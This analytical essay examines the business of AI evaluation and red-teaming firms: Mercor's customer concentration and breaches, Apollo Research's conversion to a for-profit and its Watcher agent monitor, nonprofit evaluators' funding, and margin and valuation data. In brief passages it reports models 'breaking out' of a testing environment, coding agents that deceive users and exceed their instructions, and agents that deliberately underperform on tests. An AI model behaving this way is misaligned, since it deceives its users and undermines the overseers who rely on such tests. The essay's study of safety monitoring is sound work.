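In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein points out that Mercor gets 91 percent of its revenue from one kind of customer and would be in danger if any of the big ones left. Scale AI has already lost big customers. When Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025, OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale AI because Meta competes with them, and much of that business went to Mercor.

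Mercor has responded by seeking buyers beyond the foundation-model makers. It has listed the payments company Ramp, the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank Citi as customers, and it forecasts that start-ups and large companies will together bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028. It builds each business customer a benchmark based on that company's own work. Adarsh Hiremath, the other chief executive, says a model can do well on a public test and still fail on a company's systems, policies and unusual cases. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which joined the November round, told Riley that demand will spread as open models become good enough for businesses to build on. Das has a financial interest in Mercor, and the company's accounts do not yet show the forecast shift in revenue.

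Nvidia, one of the investors in that round, is also a Mercor customer. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reported that Mercor supplies data for Nvidia's open models. Nvidia invested alongside a dozen others, so its position differs from Meta's in Scale AI, but rival model makers may still want assurances about who sees their projects.

The timing of orders is another risk. According to Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles*, a lab that starts a new push on reasoning can put thousands of doctors, lawyers or PhDs to work through Mercor, but much of that revenue can disappear as quickly if the lab pauses a training run or changes its priorities. In November 2025, a project code-named Musen, involving Meta's short videos, ended abruptly. Contractors told Forbes that its chat group had once had more than 5,000 members. Some who had earned $21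 an hour were invited to another project at $16. A Mercor spokesperson disputed the reporting, and Foody later said that the recruiting and onboarding materials had described the project as temporary.

Mercor can survive such stops better than the hypothetical red-teaming firm with fifteen salaried specialists, because it does not pay contractors between projects and so leaves that risk with them. In October 2025 AI trainers filed a class action in California against Mercor and OpenAI, arguing that they should count as employees and that the companies owed them overtime. If they win, the added costs could use up the roughly 35 percent that Mercor keeps.

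Labs could also come to need fewer people. AI can already grade answers against scoring guides that experts wrote, and Mercor told TIME that on its APEX benchmark the AI grades matched human reviewers 89 percent of the time. Labs can then get more grading from each hour of expert work, which should help the margin but could reduce orders. Mercor has hedged against this by buying Sepal AI in February 2026 and Deeptune in July. Both build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise and software scores the results. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor maintains that human experts are irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law, but its plan for a 56 percent margin seems to rely partly on work that it can reuse.

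### Breaches and fraud

In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta paused all its work with the company and had not resumed it by late July. Five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal data. Mercor's run rate nevertheless doubled between early 2026 and June.

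Forbes also reported that insiders had manipulated bonus payments and that suspected North Korean workers had joined the expert network. Mercor says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money, but this does not address the suspected North Korean workers. A contractor with a false identity may see a lab's confidential tasks even if no money goes missing, and checking the identities of 30,000 people is harder than checking those of forty.

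There are also conflicts of interest. Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it. In December 2026 the founders of micro1 and Scale AI, both competitors, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Kulikova (2026), on the Russian business site rb.ru, reports that Mercor's chief executive denied that the sales helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

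In 2026, news reports described models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta "breaking out" of Irregular's testing environment. Globes found that the reports did not seem to have harmed the company, which was raising money at the time. But investors' willingness to fund the company is poor evidence that its tests were secure. A firm that deliberately runs dangerous attacks arguably has to meet a higher standard than one that collects lawyers' answers.

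### Training budgets and safety budgets

This growth doesn't show that labs will pay similar sums for safety testing. In the autumn of 2025 Mercor had a run rate of about $450 million, while Irregular described its annual revenue as "millions". Even if that meant $9 million, Mercor's gross revenue was fifty times as large and its net revenue about seventeen times as large. The comparison covers only one testing firm, and labs also test their own models, but it is hard to explain such a wide gap by the choice of firms alone.

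Expert data makes a lab's model better at work that customers will pay for, and the lab can see the gain in its scores and order more. A red-teaming report may give the lab a reason to delay a release. The delay can still benefit the lab by preventing an expensive failure, but that benefit is hard to measure. Anthropic's leaders have reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in 2026 on simulated environments for training, which would pay for more than 5,000 red-teaming engagements at the hypothetical price of $200,000 each.

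The markets do overlap. Contrary Research lists red-teaming among the jobs for which labs need domain experts, so some of the money that marketplaces take in probably pays for safety work, though none of them publishes the share. Mercor also builds custom benchmarks for businesses, but these mostly measure whether an agent does a job to the company's standard. They would catch an agent that breaks a payroll policy but are unlikely to reveal one that deliberately underperforms in tests.

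Marketplaces could also make deep testing easier to staff. A lab that wanted two hundred virologists or fraud investigators for a month could find them through Mercor far sooner than a consultancy could hire them. But it would have to outbid training projects for the same people, some of whom already earn $200 an hour.

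## The case that sales pressure pulls evaluators away from deep work

Labs spend far more on improving their models than on having outsiders test them, so an evaluator that needs more revenue has a reason to sell work that helps improve models. The skills needed to build a good safety test are also useful for making training material and capability tests, so a firm can shift from safety testing to this other work without hiring anyone new or ever deciding to give up its original purpose.

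Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, describes this danger in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He published the essay when Apollo announced that it was becoming a for-profit company, and he wants more safety researchers to consider doing the same. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer, and a safety product as one that makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit.

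### Lessons that carry over to stronger systems

Hobbhahn thinks sales are useful if what a company learns from its product carries over to the future systems that could do extreme harm. His reason is that customers provide more evidence about failures, and sooner, than researchers would get on their own. If the lessons don't carry over, he calls such products "an actively bad idea".

A tool built for today's models must therefore still be useful on much stronger ones. Hobbhahn expects the first AI that can automate AI research to be a larger version of current systems, with more training on long tasks. Software for running evaluations would then need only modest changes. Monitors could keep working even if people could no longer read the models' reasoning, because the models would still act through code and other readable channels. He calls the assumption that future systems will resemble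 current ones "very load-bearing", and says people who think safety mainly needs theoretical progress should not be convinced by his case.

The lessons must also carry over from common problems to rare ones. Many businesses will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking private data, but very few have reason to pay for a test of whether a lab's internal model is scheming. Hobbhahn concedes that these problems differ in many ways, but they overlap in access control and monitoring, for example. Limits on what a dishonest employee can reach also limit a misaligned model, and a team could refine its monitoring methods on thousands of ordinary failures and then adapt them to scheming.

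A red-teaming firm that attacks shops' chatbots all year could apply this condition to its own work. If it learns to build an attacker that adapts to unfamiliar targets, the method may well work on an unreleased frontier model, but very little will transfer if it only learns which phrases make a particular chatbot promise refunds. Both kinds of work could bring in the same revenue, so nobody could tell from the firm's accounts which one it was doing.

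### Pulled sideways

Hobbhahn uses "getting pulled sideways" to describe the danger that a company starts with good intentions but is drawn by the prospect of profit towards work that does less for safety. In one of his examples, an organisation sells safety evaluations to labs that also want capability evaluations and simulated training environments, which are more profitable. In another, a company builds safety monitors, finds that capability analysis earns more from the same software, and shifts its effort there. He also imagines a company that builds safety tools for the labs, finds too few labs to support it, and turns to business customers without a clear argument that the new work helps with frontier risks.

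The returns that venture funds need make the shortage of labs more serious. At $200,000 per engagement, five labs would each have to buy 250 engagements a year to supply the $250 million of revenue that the hypothetical software seller needed. A firm with venture investors therefore needs much larger contracts or many more customers, and the obvious additional customers are businesses that use AI.

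Most of the pressure in these examples comes from customers, so a firm with no outside investors would face it too. Investors add to it by needing the firm to grow. Hobbhahn accepts that a lot of good safety research might be profitable only on a small scale. He suggests doing that work in a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation, and he would keep theoretical research and most governance work away from profit pressure altogether.

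Hobbhahn also warns about motivated reasoning, which he worries about in himself. Almost any decision that trades safety for profit can be defended as better for safety in the long run. Selling training environments might help an organisation grow and so increase its safety budget. Building monitors for ordinary faults might teach a team to build better monitors for dangerous ones. He thinks both arguments can be true, but that it is hard to know when they are, especially for people who want them to be.

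### Why Hobbhahn went ahead

Hobbhahn thinks safety work will need far more computing as AI does more of it. He expected an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that venture investors usually move faster than philanthropists. He also expects a large market. IT security is about 5 to 10 percent the size of the IT market, and AI safety might reach a similar share of the AI market, though he allows the share could be much lower or higher.

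If large safety companies are coming anyway, he wants people who understand extreme risks to run them. Founders who care only about profit would mostly respond to failures that customers had already suffered, which is too late for a catastrophe. But this argument assumes that the founders he wants can resist the sales pressure he describes.

Commenters on Hobbhahn's essay disagreed with him and with one another. One, who was considering building safety monitors, asked whether they would just make AI more reliable for commercial use. If unreliability holds back deployment, monitors would remove that obstacle and make developing stronger models more profitable. In a reply, Apollo accepted that monitors could make commercial AI more effective, but judged that they would do little to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time. Another commenter welcomed the commercial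 benefit because it gives companies a reason to pay for safety work. The dispute is mainly about whether faster deployment is harmful.

Another commenter thought that founders should first build something that sells, even if it does less for safety, and return to the safety product a year later with more money and a larger team. On this view, many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so people who try to design the perfect safety product from the beginning will probably fail. This could work, but it is close to the reasoning that Hobbhahn warns about. After a year the company would have customers to support, staff hired to serve them and investors who had paid for the existing business. Andrusko's warning about products that founders put off also applies here. Founders who chose this path could at least write down at the start what the later safety product would be and when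 they would begin it.

Some people in AI safety think companies founded for safety almost always drift from that purpose, and would demand strong proof of integrity from any new one. Anthropic is the best-known case, since it began as a safety company and now builds some of the most capable models. Defenders reply that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that a few examples don't establish a pattern. It is hard to say whether drift is usual without counting how many safety start-ups, and how many non-profits, kept to their purpose.

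### Apollo becomes a company

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the non-profit under which it had legally operated, and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit. It also wanted to help create a market for frontier safety.

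Apollo sold shares in a seed round, an early sale to investors, to pay for product development. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said the round was oversubscribed but did not announce the amount or the valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much growth the investors need. Apollo also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit, and bought it at that price. Otherwise the new shareholders would have received donor-funded work without paying for it.

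Apollo's main safeguard is to divide the work. A separate product arm turns research into products while the research continues, and philanthropy still funds part of the research and governance work. Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

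The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so mission directors would hold one of three and later two of six. Apollo did not mention a veto, and without one the mission directors would need other directors' votes to stop a profitable plan that harmed the mission. Even a veto might not prevent the gradual drift that Hobbhahn fears, since boards vote on large decisions and seldom on how a research team spends its time.

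One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay asked why Apollo needed to be a PBC. Ordinary companies already give up profit and justify it as good for the business in the long run, as Ben & Jerry's did, and founders can choose sympathetic directors. The commenter also thought PBCs were slightly less attractive to investors. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another PBC, replied that no investor had seemed to care when it raised its seed money. That is reassuring for founders, but it may also mean that investors don't expect the legal form to constrain a company much.

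Luthien (2026), a smaller safety organisation that wanted to sell products for AI coding agents, made the same change. Its start-up programme, Seldon Lab, accepted only for-profit companies, and Luthien thought grants moved too slowly for its market. Its charter allows an outside body to elect a director to guard the mission, but Luthien put off the appointment without setting a deadline. For now, its founders protect the mission with shares that carry seven times the usual votes. This keeps investors from taking control but does little to prevent motivated reasoning by the founders.

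Hobbhahn would rather people test an idea before they choose a legal form. He suggests funding them for six months, then treating the money as an investment if they have found a viable safety product, or as a donation if not.

### Watcher

Four weeks after its conversion, Apollo introduced Watcher, a program that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes a partnership with Tailscale, whose gateway collects records of what agents do across a customer's organisation. Watcher checked those records for more than twenty kinds of failure, including ignored instructions, deception and dangerous code. Developers could follow their agents live, and security staff could search past sessions for recurring problems.

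Apollo later made Watcher free to any team using a supported coding agent (*Watcher is now self-serve*, 2026). By then Watcher could block an agent's action, such as publishing private code, before the agent carried it out. In November 2026 Apollo Research put Watcher's use at "trillions of agent tokens a month" (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The users included multinational companies and fast-growing firms that build agents. Apollo did not publish its revenue or number of customers. Agents produce so much text that a few heavy users could account for much of the total, and free users bring in no revenue.

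Watcher still needs people to sell and install it. Apollo Research advertised for product engineers and a forward deployed engineer, a role based at customer sites that Palantir made familiar. Apollo said in the same recruitment notice that it was "doubling down" on monitoring research and planned more red-teaming campaigns with several labs.

According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its scheming team had made evaluations its second priority, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future models. Apollo reasoned that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. It still ran evaluation campaigns because it needed to observe frontier models, and by October it was moving towards embedded evaluations.

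By May the monitoring team contained both a research group and a product group, and Apollo wanted each to learn from the other. The separation announced in January is therefore only partial. By Hobbhahn's argument it has to be, because the product helps frontier safety only if the researchers learn from customers. But that contact can also expose the researchers to customers' priorities.

### What drift at Apollo would look like

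Apollo Research's changes in 2026 don't establish that sales pressure has diverted it from its original aims. It moved evaluations to second place, behind more basic research, which is usually harder to sell. A capability test would not be enough evidence either, because when Apollo launched in 2023 it already planned to demonstrate models' dangerous capabilities and show that evaluations could detect them. Selling training environments that make models better at office work would be much stronger evidence, particularly if Apollo took people off scheming research to build them.

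Watcher is a harder case because it takes Apollo into the business market, a move Hobbhahn has warned about. Apollo argues that coding agents already deceive users and exceed their instructions, so learning to catch them should help people monitor more capable systems. To judge whether the work carries over in this way, an outsider would want to know whether Apollo keeps improving its detection of deception and attempts to escape oversight when most customers ask about leaked passwords. It would also help to know whether findings from Watcher have changed how any lab monitors its models.

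Apollo still publishes monitoring research, such as a July 2026 test of how well 16 language models could score the severity of coding agents' misbehaviour. This does not show that sales of Watcher improved the research. Customers can run Watcher's monitoring and keep their records on their own machines, which protects their privacy but limits what Apollo can learn. The free version sends sessions to Apollo's cloud for grading, so Apollo may learn more from it, but an example of a misbehaving agent may contain the customer's code, which makes it hard to share with other researchers.

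Figures for staff time and computing over several years would be better evidence than any single decision. A growing product team would be no cause for concern if scheming research grew too. It would be more worrying if researchers kept moving to product work, or if Apollo began turning down evaluations with no commercial use. A mission director's resignation in protest would also be hard to dismiss. Less than a year after the conversion, the public record shows that Apollo's business product is growing, its research is continuing, and it is working more closely with the labs.

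### Evaluators without shareholders

METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has no equity investors and relies mostly on donations. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. METR's founder explains in Barnes, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it gives priority to independence and trustworthiness because it has to assess the labs' own arguments that their models are safe.

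Barnes said METR was open to donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts any gifts from lab employees, but it still relies on the labs for access to models and uses large amounts of free computing from them. It acknowledges this, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove in the reports they affect. A lab that disliked a report could still withdraw access, which might hurt METR more than losing a fee.

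METR says in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Its donors include large foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Having many donors makes it easier for METR to manage without any one of them. A ban on gifts from current lab employees would not by itself stop lab money arriving through former employees or outside shareholders, and these routes may matter more as AI companies make more people rich.

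Transluce, another non-profit, combines donations with sales. It builds AI tools for examining other AI systems, and when its founders launched it in 2024, they wanted those tools to follow publicly agreed practices. Transluce sought $11 million for the year in *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*. About 20 percent of its funding was earned revenue, which it hoped to grow into a sustainable business, while donations paid for public-interest work "even when commercial incentives diverge". Transluce therefore recognises the same danger as Hobbhahn and uses donations to counter it.

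The appeal does not set out a ban like METR's on payments from labs. But Transluce established the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for outside tests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has adopted it. SecureBio has also published assessments separately from the developers' own reports.

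FAR.AI, a research non-profit, charges the companies that build frontier models. *We are committed to transparency* explains that it does this to avoid subsidising private companies, and that it gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. This is a fair objection to free evaluations, because when METR tests a model without a fee, its donors pay for work that a wealthy company can use. By charging, FAR.AI accepts a possible conflict of interest and relies on what it calls "strict independence safeguards". A non-profit has no shareholders pressing for a return, but if it has paying customers, it still has to decide what to do when they ask for something less useful.

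Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the funding for independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable", partly because small organisations can come to depend on the companies they assess. Organisations that refuse this money depend more on donors, who have their own preferences. Supporters of safety companies argue that a research group can spend years on work that pleases grantmakers but nobody uses, whereas a company notices when customers stop buying.

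Dependence on donations can also slow hiring. METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree because lab pay was rising so fast. Still, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors' support with helping it hire excellent researchers and an experienced chief operating officer that spring. During the same period, METR published a risk assessment based on access to internal models at four large developers, so donations can pay for deep work.

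In an older post about its role as an auditor, METR wrote that doing more evaluations would depend on access, on what governments wanted, and on whether it could hire enough people without taking effort away from its scientific research. A company with more demand than staff could raise its prices and use the money to hire. METR can protect its research by declining extra evaluations, but then another evaluator has to do them or the models go without an independent test.

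## How large the margin gap is and whether investors pay for it

All three positions depend on the assumptions that software companies keep far more of each dollar of revenue than firms that sell skilled time, and that investors pay for the difference. Most private red-teaming firms don't publish their gross margins, so outsiders can't check the first assumption directly. The closest comparisons are two listed companies, NCC Group and Appen. NCC Group, which reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, sells security testing and consulting. Appen, an Australian company, sells training data and model evaluations produced by a crowd of more than a million contractors.

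### The margins on record

Established software companies have gross margins of roughly 75 percent. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), compiled by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, gives a figure of 72 percent for 309 listed companies. *Market Cycles* (2025), from the investor's newsletter Clouded Judgement, puts the median for listed software companies at 76 percent.

AI software has lower gross margins than other software. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of about 305 executives at software companies that build AI products, gives an average gross margin on those products of 45 percent in 2025. The executives forecast 53 percent for 2026 and 59 percent for 2027. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) attributes the improvement to cheaper computing, better choice of model for each request and growing revenue, not to higher prices. ICONIQ is an investment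 firm that owns stakes in companies of this kind.

NCC Group's two divisions allow a comparison of margins within one company. Its cyber security division had a gross margin of 36.6 percent in the year to September 2025, according to NCC Group's *Preliminary audited results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025). Its other division, Escode, had a gross margin of 71.4 percent. Escode sells software escrow: it holds copies of suppliers' source code in case a supplier fails. For the following year, NCC Group expects a record gross margin of 38.4 percent in cyber security, according to Quartr's *NCC Group (NCC) investor relations material* (2026).

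Appen's gross margin was 40.3 percent for 2025 (Appen, February 2026) and 36.7 percent for the first half of 2026 (Appen, *H1 FY26 results*, 2026).

| Business | Gross margin | Period | Source | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US software companies | 72% | January 2026 | NYU Stern | Revenue minus cost of goods sold, whole sector |
| Listed software companies, median | 76% | November 2025 | Clouded Judgement | The middle company's margin |
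| AI products at software companies | 45%, then 53% (projected) | 2025, 2026 | ICONIQ, an investor | Executives' survey answers |
| Escode, software escrow | 71.4% | Year to September 2025 | NCC Group | Audited results for one division |
| NCC Group's cyber security division | 36.6% | Year to September 2025 | NCC Group | Audited results, without businesses since sold |
| Appen, data and evaluation | 36.7% | First half of 2026 | Appen | Gross revenue minus pay of crowd and project staff; reviewed, not audited |
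| Mercor, expert data | 30–40% | 2026 | Sacra, an estimate | Gross revenue minus contractors' pay only |
| Listed US computer services companies | 24% | January 2026 | NYU Stern | Revenue minus cost of goods sold, whole sector |
| Private red-teaming firms | Mostly unpublished | | | |

The 35-percentage-point gap between NCC Group's two divisions is probably the most reliable figure here, because the same company prepared both margins. It is also close to the gap between Appen and the listed software companies. But a red-teaming firm that automates its attacks takes on computing costs, as Promptfoo did, which makes its costs more like those of the AI products in ICONIQ's survey than those of traditional software. If the executives' 2026 forecast is right, margins on those products are only about 15 points higher than in NCC Group's cyber division.

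NCC Group is an imperfect stand-in for a specialist red team. Its cyber division centres on 24-hour monitoring and other managed services, and AI work is a small part of what it publicises. A small firm that tests frontier models might charge more per hour, but it has to compete with the labs for staff.

### Costs that move between lines

Appen's accounts show how much a margin can depend on which labour costs are subtracted. In the first half of 2026, Appen had $119.9 million of revenue, paid its crowd workers $54.3 million and paid employees who worked on projects $21.6 million, according to its interim report filed in August (Appen, 2026). Subtracting both costs leaves $44 million, or 36.7 percent of revenue. In a footnote to its results slides, Appen (2026) defines gross margin as revenue less crowd expenses, which, taken literally, would give 54.7 percent.

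Whether a company reports gross or net revenue makes a larger difference. If Appen counted as revenue only the $65.6 million it had left after paying its crowd workers, the same $44 million of gross profit would be a 67 percent margin, close to a software company's, with no change in the work. NCC Group can't deduct its salaried consultants' pay from revenue in this way. Mercor could deduct what it pays its workers, so its 30 to 40 percent margin is comparable with Appen's reported margin but not with that of a marketplace that reports only its fee as revenue.

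Other accounting choices would lower Appen's margin. It spent $7.5 million on product development, 6.3 percent of revenue, and leaves this out of its cost of sales. If all of that work were part of serving customers, the margin would be about 30 percent. Appen also leaves out $5.7 million of information technology spending, although software companies normally count the computing that runs their product as a direct cost. Some of that spending must be on ordinary office systems, so moving all of it into the cost of sales would lower the margin too much.

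Appen's margin could be anywhere from 30 to 67 percent depending on how it is defined, so a ten-point difference between two private firms may mean little. ICONIQ's average has the same weakness, since about 300 executives may have used different definitions.

### What investors pay for a dollar of gross profit

Some investment advice does treat gross margin as a test. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) recommends that private-equity and credit investors write loan terms that trigger when gross margin is below 60 percent, and that investors in listed companies avoid professional services. Every labour-based business in the table and the average AI product would fall below the 60 percent threshold.

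Market prices show how much the margin gap is worth. NYU Stern's *Revenue Multiples by Sector (US)* (2026) divides companies' enterprise value (the market value of their shares plus debt, minus cash) by their sales. Dividing that multiple by the sector's gross margin gives the price of a dollar of gross profit.

| Listed US companies, January 2026 | Value ÷ revenue | Gross margin | Value ÷ gross profit |
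|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 11.4 | 71.7% | 15.9 |
| Business and consumer services | 2.5 | 33.4% | 7.6 |
| Information services | 2.2 | 34.1% | 6.5 |
| Computer services | 1.5 | 24.3% | 6.1 |

Investors paid 7.7 times as much for a dollar of software revenue as for a dollar of computer services revenue, and 2.6 times as much for a dollar of gross profit. Software's gross margin is 3.0 times as high. Multiplying 3.0 by 2.6 gives about 7.7, so margin and all other factors contributed about equally to the revenue gap. Compared with business and consumer services, investors paid 4.5 times as much for a dollar of software revenue and 2.1 times as much for a dollar of software gross profit.

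Gross profit still has to cover sales, research and administration. Software companies in these tables had operating margins of 33 percent, compared with 8 percent for computer services. Investors paid only 1.8 times as much per dollar of operating profit for software companies as for computer services companies.

Even that may overstate the premium for a typical software company, because a few very valuable companies seem to raise the sector's figure. In August 2026 the median listed software company was worth 4.3 times its annualised revenue, according to the venture firm Meritech (2026). With Clouded Judgement's median margin of 76 percent, this comes to 5.7 times gross profit, slightly less than the figure for the computer services sector in January. The comparison is rough, because it sets a median against a sector-wide figure and software prices moved a good deal between the two dates,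 but it suggests that investors pay the large premium only for some software companies.

In sales of whole companies, strategic buyers (other companies, not investment funds) paid a median of 6.0 times the past year's revenue for software businesses, according to Kroll's *Global Software Sector Update* (2026). Majewski's *IT Services Valuation Multiples* (2026), an analysis of more than 1,000 takeovers since 2015 for the deal adviser Aventis, found a median of 1.1 times revenue for services firms overall and 1.9 times in 56 sales of cybersecurity services firms. If the software businesses had gross margins of 76 percent and the cybersecurity firms had NCC Group's 36.6 percent, buyers paid 7.9 and 5.2 times gross profit. The software multiple is then 1.5 times the cybersecurity multiple, compared with 3.2 times when measured on revenue. However, neither margin was measured on the companies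 sold, and the two sets of deals cover different years.

Escode's sale falls between the two. AJ Bell's *NCC guides 2026 revenue growth as marginal ahead of Escode sale* (2026) reports that the investment firm TDR Capital agreed in January 2026 to buy it at an enterprise value of £275 million. That is 4.1 times Escode's revenue for the previous financial year and 5.8 times its gross profit. Escode had a software-like margin but was growing by only about 2 percent a year, and TDR paid little more per pound of gross profit than the estimate for cybersecurity services.

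Majewski adds that buyers value IT services firms on EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and almost never on revenue. NCC Group expects £235 million of cyber revenue for the year to September 2026, but only £16.3 million of adjusted EBITDA. The division would be worth about £447 million at the median revenue multiple for cybersecurity services, but £218 million at the median EBITDA multiple of 13.4. A buyer using EBITDA marks the division down for its overheads as well as the cost of its consultants. NCC Group could close most of the gap between the two valuations by reaching its target of a mid-teens EBITDA margin, even if its gross margin stayed far below that of software.

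Services companies don't always sell cheaply. Lincoln International's *Q2 2026 Professional Services Market Update* (2026) values professional services companies owned by private-equity funds at an average of 3.3 times revenue. Kroll gives the same figure for the median listed subscription software company, based on the next year's expected revenue. The match is partly a coincidence, because private-equity funds choose which services companies they buy, and a few high valuations raise an average more than a median.

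### Growth affects the price more than margin

Among software companies, growth predicts the revenue multiple better than gross margin does. Deloitte's *TMT Market Update* (2026) groups 144 listed companies by both measures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Companies growing less than 5 percent had median multiples between 2 and 3. The median rose with every step in growth, to about 10 or 11 for companies growing more than 30 percent.

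The pattern for gross margin is weaker. Companies with margins below 60 percent had multiples of about 3.5 in both periods, well below most of the others. Above 60 percent, higher margins didn't reliably come with higher multiples. The highest multiple went to companies with margins of 70 to 80 percent in one period and 60 to 70 percent in the other. Companies with margins above 85 percent had multiples of 7.0 and 5.1 in the two periods. A company with a 50 percent margin and a multiple of 3.5 is worth 7 times its gross profit, about the same as a company with a margin above 85 percent.

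Meritech's analysis reaches a similar result using free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. One extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with as large a rise in the multiple as 3.8 extra points of free-cash-flow margin. The investor Tunguz (2025), in *As the world follows every whisper & rumor from AI*, finds that shareholders value AI software companies on revenue growth, and other software companies on a broader set of measures that includes efficiency.

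These are mostly listed or acquired companies, and venture investors buying into start-ups may weigh growth and margins differently. The one well-documented case in this field, Mercor, suggests that they care even more about growth. Its investors paid at least 17 times what it keeps after paying contractors, compared with 15.9 times gross profit for the listed software sector. A red-teaming firm under pressure from its investors might therefore satisfy them by growing quickly, even with low margins.

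### Appen's rise and fall

Appen's shares reached A$42 in the technology boom of 2021, which made the company worth A$5 billion, according to Small Caps' *Appen to slash costs, close North American offices* (2024). By November 2023 it was selling new shares at 55 cents, almost 99 percent below the peak. Its revenue had fallen 24 percent in the first half of that year.

In January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end their contract and that all work would stop by March 19. Google had paid Appen $82.8 million in 2023, at a gross margin of only 26 percent, according to Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024). These payments made up 30 percent of Appen's $273 million revenue. Business News Australia's *Appen shares slump 41 per cent after Google terminates $83m contract* (2024) reports that Appen had no warning of the decision and that its shares fell 41 percent.

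Google accounted for a smaller share of Appen's gross profit than of its revenue. If Appen's overall margin in 2023 was about 37 percent, as it was in the first half, Google contributed roughly 21 percent of gross profit. Appen's share price fell by about twice that percentage. The company was already losing money and couldn't cut its overheads as fast as it lost Google's business, and investors may also have worried that other customers would leave.

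Appen's gross margin then rose to 37.7 percent in the first half of 2024, up 0.4 points on a year earlier, while revenue fell by about 18 percent, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) H1 2024 earnings summary*. Revenue from customers other than Google fell by only about 2 percent. Losing a large, low-margin customer raises the average margin of the remaining business, so anyone who followed Appen's gross margin alone would have missed the crisis. But Google's departure can't explain the whole collapse in the share price, because nearly all of the fall from A$42 came before it.

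Appen has since grown in China, where revenue rose 80 percent to $76.2 million in the first half of 2026. Its gross margins have traditionally been lower in China than elsewhere, yet the Chinese division made $12.1 million of EBITDA while the rest of the business lost $4.5 million before head-office costs. Appen still depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers supplied 68 percent of revenue, down from 71 percent a year earlier.

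### Three reasons for one low valuation

A low valuation can reflect a low gross margin, dependence on a few customers, or revenue that doesn't recur. A red-teaming firm that sells one-off engagements to a handful of labs has all three problems, so no one can tell from its revenue multiple which one investors dislike most.

Some cases partly separate the effect of low margins from that of dependence on one customer. Appen's fall in January 2024 can't have come from a worsening margin, since losing Google as a customer improved its margin. Shares in Datadog, which sells monitoring software, dropped 17 percent in the summer of 2026 after the company disclosed that its largest AI customer would spend less. Datadog raised its forecast for the year at the same time, and its shares recovered about 11 percent the next day. Meritech, a current or former Datadog investor, thinks the customer was probably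 OpenAI. Dependence on one customer can evidently worry investors even when the company sells software.

Recurrence is harder to isolate. Appen's contract with Google was dangerous because it was so large and Google could end it within two months. A customer of the same size with three years left on its contract would have been a smaller risk. NCC Group's cyber division keeps more of its revenue than one would expect from one-off engagements. Quartr's *NCC Group (NCC) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that existing customers kept up 85 percent of their earlier spending (gross revenue retention), or 94 percent including additional purchases (net retention). These figures cover managed services as well as testing, and retention for testing alone may be lower.

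Majewski's data cast some doubt on whether buyers pay much for recurring revenue alone. Managed service providers, which run customers' IT under continuing contracts, sold for a median of 1.1 times revenue in 134 deals. IT consultancies and software testing firms, which do more of their work by the project, sold for the same multiple, though the sample has only 12 testing firms. Cybersecurity services firms sold for 1.9 times revenue, which Majewski attributes to recurring revenue, scarce talent and proprietary data. Separating those three influences would require each firm's margins and contract terms.

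Larger services firms also sold for higher multiples of revenue. The median was 0.6 times revenue for firms that sold for less than $5 million and 1.6 times for those that sold for more than $500 million. A red-teaming firm with a few million dollars of revenue would probably get a low multiple even with good margins and loyal customers.

The data show that gross margin explains a large part of the difference between software and services valuations, often half or more. They can't show how much of the rest is due to each of concentration, recurrence, growth and size, because software companies tend to differ from services firms in several of these ways at once. NCC Group may soon offer a better test. Since selling Escode it has been purely a cyber security company, so its share price, adjusted for about £53 million of net cash, now shows how investors value a services business with a 38 percent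 margin and fairly loyal customers.

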